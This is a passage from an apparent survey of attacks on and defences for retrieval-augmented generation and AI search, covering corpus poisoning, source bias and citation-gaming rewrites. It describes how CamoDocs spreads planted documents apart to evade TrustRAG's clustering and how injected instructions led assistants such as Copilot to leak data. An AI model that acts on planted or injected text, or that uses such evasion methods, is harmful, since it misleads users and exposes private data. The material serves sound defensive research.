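Before training on relevance labels, E5 strongly favoured AI text on SciFact and human text on NQ320K. Afterwards it moderately favoured AI text on both, so its preference reversed on NQ320K and greatly weakened on SciFact. These results are evidence against a fixed bias in all dense retrievers, but they don't support the view that this training always increases it.

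Balog and colleagues found almost no source bias in the reranker RankT5, which gave nearly the same scores to their 4,000 original passages and the rewritten versions. The few changes went equally in both directions. They used the same rewriting instruction as Dai and colleagues, but a different writing model, ranking model and set of questions. Source bias seems to depend on the combination of these, so operators would need to measure it in their own systems.

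PoisonedRAG and MIRAGE already use a language model to write their planted documents. But the source-bias experiments compare honest rewrites of the same content, so they don't show whether a language model's style helps an attack enough to make source bias exploitable.

### The RGB model of AI text returning to the web

When people publish AI answers, search engines index them, and AI systems can then retrieve them when writing new answers. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) simulates this loop for a new topic that nobody has written about yet.

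Their RGB model gives each possible answer a colour. Blue and green answers are good, with qualities of 0.5 and 0.4, and red answers are bad, with a quality of 0.1. The model tracks copies of these answers in five places: outside sources such as journalists and researchers, the web, the training data, the search engine and the language model. Copies move between them in the following ways:

- People post new answers from outside sources on the web, and the search engine indexes them.
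- Curators add answers to the training data, half from outside sources and half from search results. The language model then learns from this data.
- People reuse search results in new web pages.
- People reuse AI answers in new web pages, and their feedback on those answers also adjusts the language model.

The AI system draws its answers from both the language model and the search engine, as a RAG system does. Copies disappear over time; a web page, for example, lasts 100 days on average.

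Popular answers are more likely to be picked for copying, but each step also has a quality filter. An answer of colour *c* and quality *q*_c passes the filter with probability

*r*_c = (*q*_c + *C*) / Σ(*q*ᵢ + *C*)

The sum covers all three colours, and *C* describes how careless the step is. The table gives the formula's results for the values used in the simulations.

| *C* | Blue | Green | Red | Steps with this value |
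|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 55.3% | 42.1% | 2.6% | Curating training data |
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | Indexing by the search engine |
| 0.1 | 46.2% | 38.5% | 15.4% | Reusing search results or AI answers today |
| 1 | 37.5% | 35.0% | 27.5% | Posting new answers; reusing AI answers in the future |

Garetto and colleagues compare three scenarios. In the first, generative AI doesn't exist. In the second, meant to resemble the present, people reuse ten search results for every AI answer. In the third, a possible future, they reuse ten AI answers for every search result and check them less carefully. Curators also add answers to the training data ten times as fast.

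The main outcome is the share of bad answers among all reused answers on the web. At the end of the present scenario, this share is slightly lower than in the world without AI, perhaps because the language model also draws on carefully chosen training data. The future scenario ends with about ten times as many bad answers as either of the others, and almost all of them come from the AI system. In both scenarios with AI, 60–70% of the language model's information on the topic has passed through an earlier AI answer.

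Early luck matters a great deal, because if a bad answer happens to spread first, the loops keep copying it. This is less likely if the AI system often declines to answer while little has been written, but then more people are left without an answer. The share of bad answers also rose when the simulated AI system mixed two answers at random. People who combined search results did better than the basic model only if they could always tell which source was best.

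The tenfold increase depends on the assumption that people will become less careful. The future scenario also changes several other settings at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. The model may be too optimistic because bad answers come only from outside sources, never from the AI system itself. It also leaves out source bias, which could give AI-written pages a further advantage in search. Garetto and colleagues say that the absolute values are not meaningful, because many of the settings are unknown or change within months. The model is better suited to testing the effect of changing one setting.

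### Comparing the simulations with real data

Garetto and colleagues compared one part of their argument with data from Stack Exchange, a group of sites where people answer questions and vote on the answers. On Stack Overflow, its programming site, half of the questions received their eventual best answer within 77 minutes. But for 10% of questions, voters took more than a year to rank that answer first. An AI system that answers a new question immediately may therefore do so long before people have worked out which answer is right. However, votes are an imperfect sign of quality, and some of the delay may simply be because few people visit old questions.

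Measurements of AI-written text cover some kinds of document better than others. Balog and colleagues cite estimates from late 2024 that language models had helped to write up to 18% of consumer complaints about financial services and 24% of corporate press releases. Neither figure can be used as an estimate of the share of AI text on the web as a whole or in search results, although press releases often appear on the web. AI assistance also ranges from correcting grammar to writing the entire text.

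The model's main prediction concerns how many reused answers are bad, so even an exact count of AI-written pages wouldn't test it. Evidence on how well people check answers is more useful, because adding some AI text did no harm in the simulations while people remained careful. Garetto and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information, and users overlooked it 39% of the time. ChatGPT has improved since then, so errors are probably rarer now. But fewer errors could make people check less, and the remaining ones would then be more likely to reach the web.

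## Defences and what they withstand

An operator can try to stop a bad document at any stage between the collection and the answer. Most research covers the later stages. Xu and colleagues surveyed four defence papers on the collection itself, 12 that mainly protect retrieval, 21 that limit the damage after retrieval and 19 that protect private content. The results are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks, data and limits on the attacker.

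### Screening documents before indexing

A company can record where each document came from and restrict who may add one. D-RAG decentralises both tasks, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptographic records to trace an answer back through its evidence. These records show who supplied a document but not whether it is true. An attacker who takes over an employee's account can still plant a document that has a valid record.

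A search engine on the open web can't vet every author, so it must rely on other signals, such as the text itself. One common filter flags text with high perplexity, which should catch the gibberish that early gradient-based attacks produced, but fluent text gets past it. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the perplexity of planted and genuine passages overlapped considerably. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter on web pages rewritten to win citations from AI search. The filter flagged 4.5% of ordinary pages but only 2.4% of the rewritten ones (15 of 616). Trained guards detect familiar attacks much better, but in the product-search tests they raised many false alarms once attacks became rare.

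### Weighting sources by reliability

A system can also weight sources by credibility, as RA-RAG does. In the simplest version, an answer's score is the sum of the weights of the sources that support it. Suppose an attacker plants five blogs claiming that an internet provider has weekly outages, and the regulator's report contradicts them. With equal weights, the blogs win five to one. If each blog has a weight of 0.1 and the regulator has 0.9, the regulator wins by 0.9 to 0.5, and the attacker would need ten blogs to beat it.

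The protection depends on how accurate the weights are. If the system estimates reliability from how often sources agree, an attacker can build several sites that agree with one another to earn higher weights. Giving a whole site a single weight also works badly where strangers can post. The Fudan articles, for example, entered AI answers through platforms that the tools already cited often.

### Detecting clusters of planted text

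Planted texts that target the same question tend to resemble one another. For retrievers that use the cosine, this follows partly from geometry. If two texts each have a similarity of *s* to the question, and *s* is high, their similarity to each other is at least

2*s*² − 1

If two texts each have a similarity of *s* = 0.95 to the question, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.80. At *s* = 0.8, the minimum is only 0.28. An attacker who makes several texts very similar to the question therefore also makes them similar to each other.

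TrustRAG looks for groups of planted documents. It splits the retrieved documents into two clusters based on their vectors and treats an unusually tight cluster as suspicious. Before removing a cluster, it checks how much wording the documents share, so that it doesn't discard genuine documents whose vectors are close to that of a single planted one. In the second stage, the language model writes down information from its training that is relevant to the question, compares this with the remaining documents, sets aside those that conflict or seem irrelevant, and chooses the more reliable basis for its answer.

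Zhou and colleagues tested both stages against PoisonedRAG with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer on Natural Questions.

| Planted among five documents | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering does little against a single planted document, which has nothing to cluster with. In that case the second stage provides most of the protection.

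With both stages of the defence, the model answered 82% of the questions correctly when there was no attack and 83% when all five documents were planted. Planted documents could hardly have supplied those correct answers, so the protection must have come from what the model learned in training. That knowledge was likely to help here, because the model could answer 70% of these old public questions without any documents.

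In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional material that no model could have learned. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. General-purpose models have never seen a company's internal files either, so TrustRAG may work worst in the systems that most need retrieval.

### Answering from each document separately

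RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, keeps a planted text from affecting how the model treats the other documents. The model answers the question using one document, or one small group of documents, at a time. The system then combines the answers, taking a vote for multiple-choice questions.

Voting makes it possible to calculate the worst an attacker can do. Suppose the system retrieves ten documents. Seven lead to the right answer, one leads to a wrong answer, and two are unrelated to the question and produce no vote. An attacker who can replace any two documents does most damage by removing two that support the right answer and adding two that support the wrong one:

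right answer: 7 − 2 = 5 votes

wrong answer: 1 + 2 = 3 votes

The right answer still wins. In general, if *a* documents support the right answer and *b* support its closest rival, the right answer survives *r* replacements when

*a* − *b* > 2*r*

Here 6 is greater than 4, so the guarantee holds. A third replacement would produce a 4–4 tie and break the guarantee. An attacker who can only add documents has less freedom, because new documents push out the lowest-ranked ones. If the two unrelated documents rank lowest, the result is 7 to 3.

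The calculation holds whatever the planted documents contain, whether false evidence or injected instructions, even if the attacker knows the question, the model's weights and every detail of the defence.

RobustRAG depends on having enough good documents. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, its guaranteed accuracy fell to zero when the attacker controlled five of the ten documents. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested it against the PoisonedRAG attack. On the Natural Questions dataset, RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer 27% of the time with one planted document among five, 63% with three and 83% with five.

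A question that only one source can answer is just as difficult. If one page supports the right answer and the other nine produce no vote, a single planted page ties the vote. If the planted page also displaces the genuine one, the attacker's answer gets the only vote. Questions that require combining several documents are a problem even without an attack, because no single document contains the whole answer. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones.

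The vote also protects only what most of the documents support. If seven outdated pages agree, RobustRAG will reliably return the outdated answer.

#### Voting on free text

Answers to open questions are harder to count as votes, because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and keeps the keywords whose count reaches the smaller of 3 and 0.2 × *n*, where *n* is the number of documents that produced an answer. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords alone. With ten answers, a keyword must appear in at least two, so a word found only in one planted document is dropped. With five answers, one appearance is enough, so the planted word is kept. Like ordinary voting, the method is weakest when few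 documents address the question.

Xiang and colleagues calculated how often they could guarantee a correct answer if any one of ten retrieved documents was planted. Using 100 questions per dataset and pages from Google Search, they could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26–38% of short-answer ones.

With Mistral 7B and RobustRAG's keyword method, accuracy on one short-answer set was 71% without an attack and 72% under PoisonedRAG, but the guaranteed accuracy was only 38%. PoisonedRAG wasn't designed to defeat RobustRAG, and an attack designed to do so might leave accuracy anywhere between 38% and 72%. An operator can't calculate the guarantee for a live question, because the calculation requires the correct answer and a set of documents known to be clean.

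A later defence, *PRA-RAG* (2026), also has a provable limit. It draws several subsets of three texts from the eight it retrieves and combines the results. In its default test, only one of the eight texts is planted, so it too assumes that most of the retrieved texts are genuine.

### A defence against manipulative GEO

Voting and clustering are designed for attacks that plant false answers. A publisher who uses GEO may rewrite a page in the style that language models tend to cite, without changing any facts. In September 2026, Li and colleagues proposed GEO Defender as a defence for this case. Unlike Xu, Guo and Xiong's reward scheme, it doesn't need a page's earlier version.

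The first part adjusts a small reranker. For each training question, the reranker scores an original page, a rewritten copy of it and another relevant page. Training compares each document's new ranking probability with its old one:

*r*(document) = log(new probability / old probability)

The training objective rewards a higher *r* for each of the two honest pages than for the rewritten copy. Another term keeps the two honest pages' *r* values close together, so that the reranker doesn't learn to promote one over the other.

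The second part is a list of rules that the generator receives with the documents. Another language model drafts the rules by comparing answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that cited it or ignored useful legitimate pages. The rules describe signs that a page is manipulated or sound, and the generator uses them to determine whether to rely on a page, keep it as a fallback or leave it out.

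Li and colleagues built the defence from 36 examples and tested it on 616 others. They made the test examples by applying seven rewriting methods, four of which were not used in training, to pages for 88 questions. Each question came with ten pages, one of them rewritten, and the reranker passed five to the model. An attack counted as successful if the answer cited the rewritten page. Across five recent models, the defence reduced the average success rate from 50.3% to 6.2%.

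The results for GPT-5.5 separate the two parts. The last column compares the number of citations to other pages with the number of citations in answers written before any page was altered.

| Defence | Answers citing the rewritten page | Citations of other pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Rules only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
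| Both | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The fixed warning performed poorly on both counts because it made the model less likely to cite anything. GEO Defender had little effect on the other pages. Across all five models, their citations averaged 94.1% with the defence and 87.8% without it. A language model rated the defended answers about as good on average as answers written from unaltered pages, though GPT-5.5's were slightly worse.

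These figures leave out an important harm to honest publishers. Li and colleagues write that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, not mechanism, but the defence can only respond to the result. A charity that used a GEO tool to present its accurate advice more clearly might lose almost all its citations. The size of this harm is unknown because nobody had rewritten any of the "other pages", so the test included no honestly optimised ones.

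The 50.3% also overstates the effect of the rewriting, because it includes citations the original pages would have received anyway. The ordinary reranker kept 345 of the 616 rewritten pages (56%), while choosing five of every ten pages at random would have kept about half.

### Limiting what the model may do

An operator who can't stop every hostile document can still limit the harm from those that get through. One danger is the "confused deputy", a system with broad permissions that acts for someone who lacks them. Tran and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

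The remedy for unauthorised access to documents is to check users' permissions when they ask a question. AC-RAG builds these checks into retrieval. Retrieval Pivot covers collections of linked documents and repeats the check at every link the system follows.

Similar rules can apply to actions. After an email assistant has read a message from outside the company, the software around the model could stop it from opening web addresses or sending messages until the user approves. This would block the route EchoLeak needed to send data out, however persuasive the injected instruction was. But users who have to approve many requests may stop reading them.

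Permissions don't stop a legitimate user from extracting a collection one question at a time. Some defences use differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness so that no single record has much effect on the output. The privacy loss normally grows with each answer. DP-SynRAG avoids this by creating a synthetic version of the collection once and answering every later question from it. It is one of only two defences in Xu and colleagues' survey that protect against an open-ended series of questions. However, the synthetic records may lose details that an honest user needs.

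### Checking the answer against its sources

After the generator writes an answer, a second model can compare each claim with the cited pages. This can catch invented details and misplaced citations, and the verifier in the large audit of Google's AI Overviews was fairly accurate. But the check fails against a planted document, because the document supports the false claim.

Comparing sources is more useful there. RAGShield checks numerical claims across sources and over time, so it could flag a page that reported 52 outages when the others reported three. However, it needs a second source, and an honest update can look like an anomaly when the other pages are out of date.

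Some tools, such as RAG-Forensics, trace a harmful answer back to the passages responsible, which the operator can then remove. This comes too late for people who have already received the answer, but it can protect those who ask afterwards.

### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. It is a much harder test than replaying an old attack, because a defence may depend on a feature of the old attack that the attacker can easily change. Xiang and colleagues sought a mathematical guarantee partly because adaptive attacks had overturned many earlier claims of robustness in AI security. Tests with adaptive attacks are still rare in this field, and Xu and colleagues name RobustRAG and RAGShield as notable exceptions.

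When Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG, they removed the question from the planted documents and varied the documents' style and reasoning. The attack still succeeded no more than 14% of the time, but the test was only partial because none of these changes directly targeted TrustRAG's clustering step.

CamoDocs does target it. Each planted document combines a harmless passage about the question with a passage supporting the false answer. The attacker then replaces words in the harmless passages to increase their average distance from their common centre:

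*L* = (1/*n*) × Σ ‖**e**ⱼ − **c**‖

Here **e**ⱼ is the vector of the *j*th harmless passage and **c** is the average of all *n* vectors. TrustRAG looks for documents that lie close together, and the attack pushes them apart. A small language model rejects replacements that would make the text sound too unnatural. The attacker measures the distances with a different retriever, so they don't need access to the target's.

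Jung and colleagues tested CamoDocs and three older attacks against seven defences. For CamoDocs, they planted ten documents per question. One defence, a simple filter that removes any document containing a near copy of the question, kept the success rate of each older attack below 12%, because all three copy the question to get retrieved. CamoDocs doesn't, so the filter has much less to detect. Averaged over the defences, CamoDocs succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 55% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

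TrustRAG resisted CamoDocs better than the other defences, but it reduced accuracy, as already described. RobustRAG did poorly, but its guarantee didn't cover this test, in which at least half of the retrieved documents were planted.

The defences still made the attack harder. When Jung and colleagues added the question to the CamoDocs documents, the attack did better against several defences but much worse against the filter. An attacker trying to evade clustering faces a similar trade-off, because spreading the documents apart limits how close they can all be to the question. Combining several defences might therefore help, but the combination would need to be tested against an attacker who knows about all of them.

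### What the defences cost

A defence slows the system for every user, including the great majority whose questions nobody has attacked. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, TrustRAG roughly doubled the time per question, and RobustRAG took 11 to 12 times as long as an undefended system. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The difference may depend on whether the system processes the separate documents in parallel or one after another.

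Accuracy can suffer too. In Zhou and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, RobustRAG lowered accuracy from 71% to 61% without an attack, but raised it from 26% to 51% when one document in five was planted. If *p* is the share of questions under attack, the gain equals the loss when

25*p* = 10(1 − *p*), so *p* = 29%

Based on a rival team's test, RobustRAG would improve overall accuracy only if attackers targeted more than 29% of questions. But Xiang and colleagues, who developed RobustRAG, found little or no loss of accuracy on most question-answering tasks. An operator may also accept some loss on ordinary questions to prevent a few very harmful answers, for example about medicines.

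Source weighting disadvantages publishers without an established reputation. A rule based on past reputation gives a low weight both to a local blogger who is the first to document a provider's outages and to a blog set up yesterday by a dishonest competitor, because neither has a record of reliability. With the weights used earlier, one mistaken report from a large publisher would outweigh correct reports from eight small ones. If a low weight also means fewer citations, small publishers may struggle to build the reputation that would raise it.

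The table lists the main defences. "No common test" means that published results don't allow a fair comparison.

| Defence | Failure mode addressed | Strongest test passed | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | Planted documents in a controlled collection | No common test | A hijacked account has a valid record |
| Source weighting | Many planted pages from weak sources | No common test | Favours established publishers; trusted sites may accept strangers' posts |
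| TrustRAG | Several similar planted documents | 2% attack success with all five documents planted | Accuracy fell from 29% to 6% on material the model didn't know |
| RobustRAG | A minority of planted documents | Guaranteed answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, whatever one document in ten contains | No guarantee against a planted majority or when only one source has the answer |
| GEO Defender | Pages rewritten to win citations | Seven rewriting methods, four of them new to it | No test with an adaptive attacker or with honestly optimised pages |
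| Limits on permissions and actions | Data leaks and unauthorised actions | No common test | Doesn't prevent a false answer |
| Checking claims against cited pages | Invented details and misplaced citations | Agreement with people on 98 of 100 claims in the AI Overviews audit | A planted page supports its own false claim |

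## Who studies these failures

Researchers who plant false documents, journalists who grade news answers and engineers who patch assistants all work on the same systems, but they have different training and mostly publish in different places. Retrieval researchers have dealt with dishonest publishers the longest, because people were manipulating search rankings well before language models wrote answers.

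### From web spam to neural rankers

Early web spammers stuffed pages with popular search terms and built networks of sites that linked to one another. In 2005 researchers began meeting at AIRWeb, a workshop series on adversarial information retrieval on the web. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina presented a taxonomy of web spam there that year, which papers on search attacks still cite. In 2011 Castillo and Davison published a 110-page survey, *Adversarial Web Search*.

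In *Robust Information Retrieval*, a 2024 tutorial for the SIGIR conference, Liu, Zhang and colleagues connect this history to attacks on newer systems. Keyword stuffing once worked well, but statistical filters now catch it easily. After search systems adopted neural networks, researchers began to simulate subtler attacks. Some target the retriever through planted documents, backdoors or unusual character encodings. Others target the ranker by swapping words in a page or adding a trigger string or a prompt.

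These researchers ask whether a search system keeps working under abnormal conditions. The tutorial distinguishes four kinds of robustness:

- resistance to attackers who want to change the ranking;
- performance on unfamiliar queries and documents;
- performance on the worst individual queries, which a good average can hide;
- performance on rare queries and documents.

Of the problems this field studies, only resistance to attackers involves an adversary, so it was already studying attacks and accidents together before anyone proposed VulGen. In a typical experiment, researchers alter some documents or queries in a standard test collection and measure how the ranking changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the attacks target a single stage of the system and suggest looking for an attack that works at every stage. Product-search tests by Yin and colleagues later showed how much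 an attack's success can change when it has to get through all the stages.

Other retrieval researchers use game theory. In 2022, Kurland and Tennenholtz used the term "competitive search" for a game in which publishers revise their pages in response to the ranking, and the search engine's rules determine which revisions benefit them. Xu, Guo and Xiong's plan to reward verifiable edits follows similar reasoning.

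Researchers from the two lines of work organised a workshop at SIGIR 2025 in Padua. The team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences had worked on attacks, defences and evaluation, and the team from the Technion in Israel had worked on game theory. In *Robust-IR @ SIGIR 2025*, Liu, Nachimovsky and colleagues (2025) complain that research on robustness is fragmented and that people working on theory, evaluation, methods, applications and social effects do not cite one another.

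Their programme had a heading for each of the five areas. The methods heading covered data poisoning, adversarial documents, typing errors and mistakes that spread from the retriever to the generator. The social impact heading covered biased queries, fairness and the effect of truthful information on users. Their list of potential reviewers included Zou and Geng, who worked on PoisonedRAG, and Zhong and Su, who each led work on a gradient-based poisoning attack. The organisers therefore knew who was building attacks on RAG, whether or not those people took part.

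### Security researchers and their catalogues

Security researchers specify an attacker's goal and level of access, then study what that attacker can make the system do. They usually report an attack success rate and then test the attack against existing defences. Their main venues include USENIX Security, where PoisonedRAG and the work on blocker documents appeared, and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS).

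The fields overlap. *Order-Disorder*, an attack on neural ranking models, appeared at the security conference CCS in 2022. In 2020, Song, Rush and Shmatikov presented "semantic collisions", unrelated texts that a model treats as similar, at the language-processing conference EMNLP. Shmatikov later worked on blocker documents and the Cornell Tech attack on research agents.

Newer attacks go beyond text. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on poisoning a collection of document images with a single picture, another on medical systems that retrieve both images and text, and a third on using a system's own safety guardrails to block answers.

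Security organisations also maintain catalogues, which give developers and researchers common names for attacks. Three of them cover much of this subject:

- **OWASP's list for language-model applications** ranks ten risks for people who build software. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection, poisoning, and weaknesses in the vectors and embeddings that RAG systems use. It also includes misinformation, which needs no attacker.
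- **MITRE ATLAS** sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's immediate aim and the technique used, and adds case studies. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer networks.
- **NIST's taxonomy**, the report by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, among other things. It is the most useful of the three for writing a threat model.

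Operators can use these catalogues as checklists, but none measures how often an attack gets through a complete search pipeline. Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list, yet the fixed instruction in the product-search tests succeeded in less than a fifth of end-to-end trials. OWASP's ranking covers many kinds of application, including agents that can send messages or delete files, so it may not match the risk for a search engine that only writes answers.

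### Language, users and newsrooms

Language-processing researchers mostly study the generator. They developed the measures of citation recall and precision and did much of the work on hallucination. They also held conference tutorials on robustness and security in 2021 and 2023, but Liu and colleagues point out that these didn't focus on search.

Researchers of user behaviour study what people do with the answers these systems give. Their methods include controlled experiments, surveys and browsing records. One venue for this work is CHIIR, a conference on human information interaction and retrieval, which held a workshop on academic search with generative AI in 2026. According to the *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search (GAI&AS)* (2026), the organisers plan a second workshop and want to involve academic librarians and developers from the publishing industry.

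INFUSE, a workshop held at the European Conference on Information Retrieval on 2 April 2026, dealt with questions that have no settled answer. Rieger, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the First INFormation Access in Uncertainty ScEnarios (INFUSE) Workshop*, describe three such situations, in which information is scarce, is changing quickly, or is disputed. They argue that search systems and language models are built mainly to produce answers, so they hide the limits of what anyone knows. They also ask how to handle "data voids", where information is lacking and low-quality content can easily fill the gap. The Fudan posts about an invented concept filled such a void.

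In one of the invited talks, Norbert Fuhr proposed a logic with four truth values instead of two. A statement can be true, false, unknown or inconsistent, and the probabilities of the four must add up to one. Take the claim that an internet provider had an outage on Monday, with invented probabilities:

0.5 (true) + 0.1 (false) + 0.3 (unknown) + 0.1 (inconsistent) = 1

A system limited to true and false would have to divide the remaining 0.4 between them, so a reader could no longer tell missing evidence from conflicting evidence. Fuhr's example was summarising hotel reviews, which are often incomplete and contradictory.

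At the same workshop, Bink, Risius and colleagues questioned whether a correct final answer is the right measure of a good search. Their model, B-ELS, scores behaviour such as stopping too early, looking at only one side of an issue and giving weight to poor evidence. They applied it to an earlier experiment in which some participants received advice on searching well. Participants without the advice tended to read fewer viewpoints and use weaker evidence. But each pattern of behaviour included both people who reached the right answer and people who didn't. A test that counts only correct answers would therefore miss risky habits in people who happened to be right.

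Broadcasters and journalists know their subject matter and can compare an answer with the reporting behind it, as in the EBU and BBC audit. They test the same products the public uses, but usually cannot see which stage failed. The companies' own teams can see the searches, the retrieved pages and the model, and only they can repair the product. They also decide what to publish. For example, Microsoft has said that nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against customers, and outsiders can do little to check this.

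### Sixteen mechanisms of wider harm

Some retrieval researchers study effects on society that no test of a single answer can measure. In *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) use a framework by Gausen and colleagues that separates consequences, mechanisms and risks. A consequence is a broad change, such as the concentration of power. A mechanism is a more specific process that contributes to that change, so someone might intervene there. Risks are the resulting dangers to society, retrieval research and the environment.

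| Consequence | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Disruption of the information ecosystem | Search engine manipulation; pollution of the web with low-quality AI content; the "game of telephone" effect; worsening retrieval quality; unmoderated access to open models; the paradox of reuse |
| Concentration of power | Compute and data moat; AI persuasion; AI alignment |
| Marginalisation | Appropriation of data labour; bias amplification; AI exploitation and doxing |
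| Decay of innovation | Industry capture; pollution of research artefacts |
| Ecological impact | Resource demand and waste; persuasive advertising |

Most of the attacks in the security literature fit under one of the sixteen, search engine manipulation. Mitra and colleagues include prompt injection, cheap content farms, and simulated users whose fake clicks distort the ranking under this heading. They also suggest that a publisher could run the language model that a search engine uses to label relevance, or a similar one, and revise a page until the model labels it highly relevant. The experiments on inserted query words suggest that this could work on some models.

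Several of the other mechanisms need no attacker. In the "game of telephone", the model slightly distorts a source when passing it on. In the "paradox of reuse", a search engine depends on sites such as Wikipedia but sends them fewer visitors when it displays their content on its own pages. Fewer clicks can also lower retrieval quality, because search engines have long learned from which links people click. People who read a finished answer click less, so the engine gets weaker feedback even when its answers are good.

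Mitra and colleagues call their account incomplete and speculative, and the table doesn't rank the mechanisms by size or likelihood. The table is more useful as a list of things to study than as a set of findings.

Allan, Choi and colleagues used it that way in *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (2024). Their report came out that December, after 44 experts met in Washington in July to plan research for the next five to ten years. By main affiliation, 24 worked in information retrieval, 12 in language processing and 8 on other AI topics. The count has no category for security. The group on social effects adopted all sixteen mechanisms and examined two in detail.

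To study the game of telephone, Allan and colleagues want researchers to measure how often models misrepresent retrieved documents. They also want user studies of whether people notice references, open them, or trust an answer too much because it has many. Over ten years, they hope for conversational agents that play devil's advocate and prompt people to question what they read. On AI persuasion, they ask how a system's power to change opinions interacts with its owner's business model, and how outside researchers could audit it.

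Some of these questions already had partial answers. Liu, Zhang and Liang measured citation support in 2023, and Li and Aral found in 2025 that even invented links raised people's trust. Persuasion for profit is harder to study from outside the company, because researchers would need to know what it has trained its system to achieve. The report expresses doubt that every mechanism can be measured and then reduced.

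### The plan for VulGen

Sun and colleagues proposed VulGen to bring several of these groups together. They scheduled it for 24 July 2026, the last day of SIGIR in Melbourne, and required in-person attendance. The proposal lists three aims: to define the vulnerabilities of generative retrieval systems and make them better known, to build a community across disciplines and career stages, and to discuss current problems in the hope of starting new research.

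Four of the seven organisers work at RMIT University in Melbourne: doctoral candidates Shuoqi Sun, Sara Allawati and Madhurima Khirbat, and senior lecturer Damiano Spina. The others are Laura Dietz of the University of New Hampshire, Maarten de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam and Bhaskar Mitra, an independent researcher in Montréal. In earlier work, Dietz led the study of circular LLM judges, de Rijke helped write the robustness tutorial, and Mitra led the work on the sixteen mechanisms. Sun studies how search interfaces affect people and how SEO can manipulate rankers built on language models.

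None of the organisers' biographies describes a security specialist. The connection to security came largely from the keynote speaker, Christopher Leckie, and from whoever answered the invitation. Of the nine programme committee members, three were from Amazon and one was from Microsoft.

The proposal lists eight applications to examine: question answering, LLM judges, ranking, query expansion, synthetic data, search agents, personal assistants, and generated video and audio. It then lists five kinds of vulnerability. The last column below is not in the proposal.

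| Vulnerability | Examples in the proposal | Needs an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-hat SEO | Text injected into documents or queries | Yes |
| Adversarial attacks | Corpus poisoning (misprinted as "positioning") and backdoors | Yes |
| Systemic bias or consequences | LLM narcissism, biased output | No |
| Misleading or harmful output | Misinformation, polarised content | No |
| Human-centred impacts | Intellectual laziness | No |

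Sun and colleagues offer these as representative examples but leave out leaks of private data, which are the main subject of a quarter of the attack papers that Xu and colleagues surveyed.

The call for abstracts asked for two pages on a new attack, an effect on users, a benchmark or tool, a theory, a survey or a view from industry. An earlier version, VulGen's *Call for Submissions*, split these into eight kinds of "statement", including one for practical demonstrations. The committee would judge abstracts by their relevance, significance and potential to start a discussion. Accepted abstracts would go on the website but not into formal proceedings. This suits early ideas, but a success rate reported there would have had only light review.

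The timetable gave two hours to group discussion, including lunch, and another hour to reporting back. Each group would describe new vulnerabilities as case studies with three parts: the context, the retrieval task and the vulnerability itself. For the internet provider example, an entry might read:

- **Context:** an assistant answers questions about internet providers from the open web.
- **Task:** rank pages for a question about one provider's reliability.
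- **Vulnerability:** a competitor's page that repeats the question ranks above the regulator's report.

Participants from any field could fill in this form, but it has no place to record the attacker's knowledge and abilities or a measured success rate. An attack that requires the retriever's weights could therefore look much like one that requires only a blog.

### The joint panel with JEDI

The day was to end with a 45-minute panel shared with another SIGIR workshop, with two or three speakers from the two organising committees. Mitra, Mckay and colleagues (2026) describe that other workshop in *Justice, Emancipation, Democracy, and Information Access (JEDI)*. They argue that search systems are political and that retrieval research has ignored this by treating relevance as the only measure of success. They planned for participants to identify threats to democracy and justice, imagine better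 ways of getting information, and draft a manifesto. Mitra helped to organise both workshops.

JEDI's organisers worry that the operator of a system, or a government that gains control over the operator, could manipulate the system's answers. Most threat models leave out this danger. In the attacks described so far, an outsider tries to mislead a system whose operator wants it to work properly. An owner who wanted ChatGPT or Google to favour a political party would not need to plant documents, so defences against planted documents would not help.

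### Whether earlier workshops covered the same ground

Sun and colleagues list 20 related workshops held from 2023 to 2025. Ten took place at retrieval conferences, three at recommender-system conferences, and seven at conferences on machine learning, language processing or security. They conclude that none focused on the vulnerabilities of generative systems in retrieval together with their effects on system design, user experience and bias.

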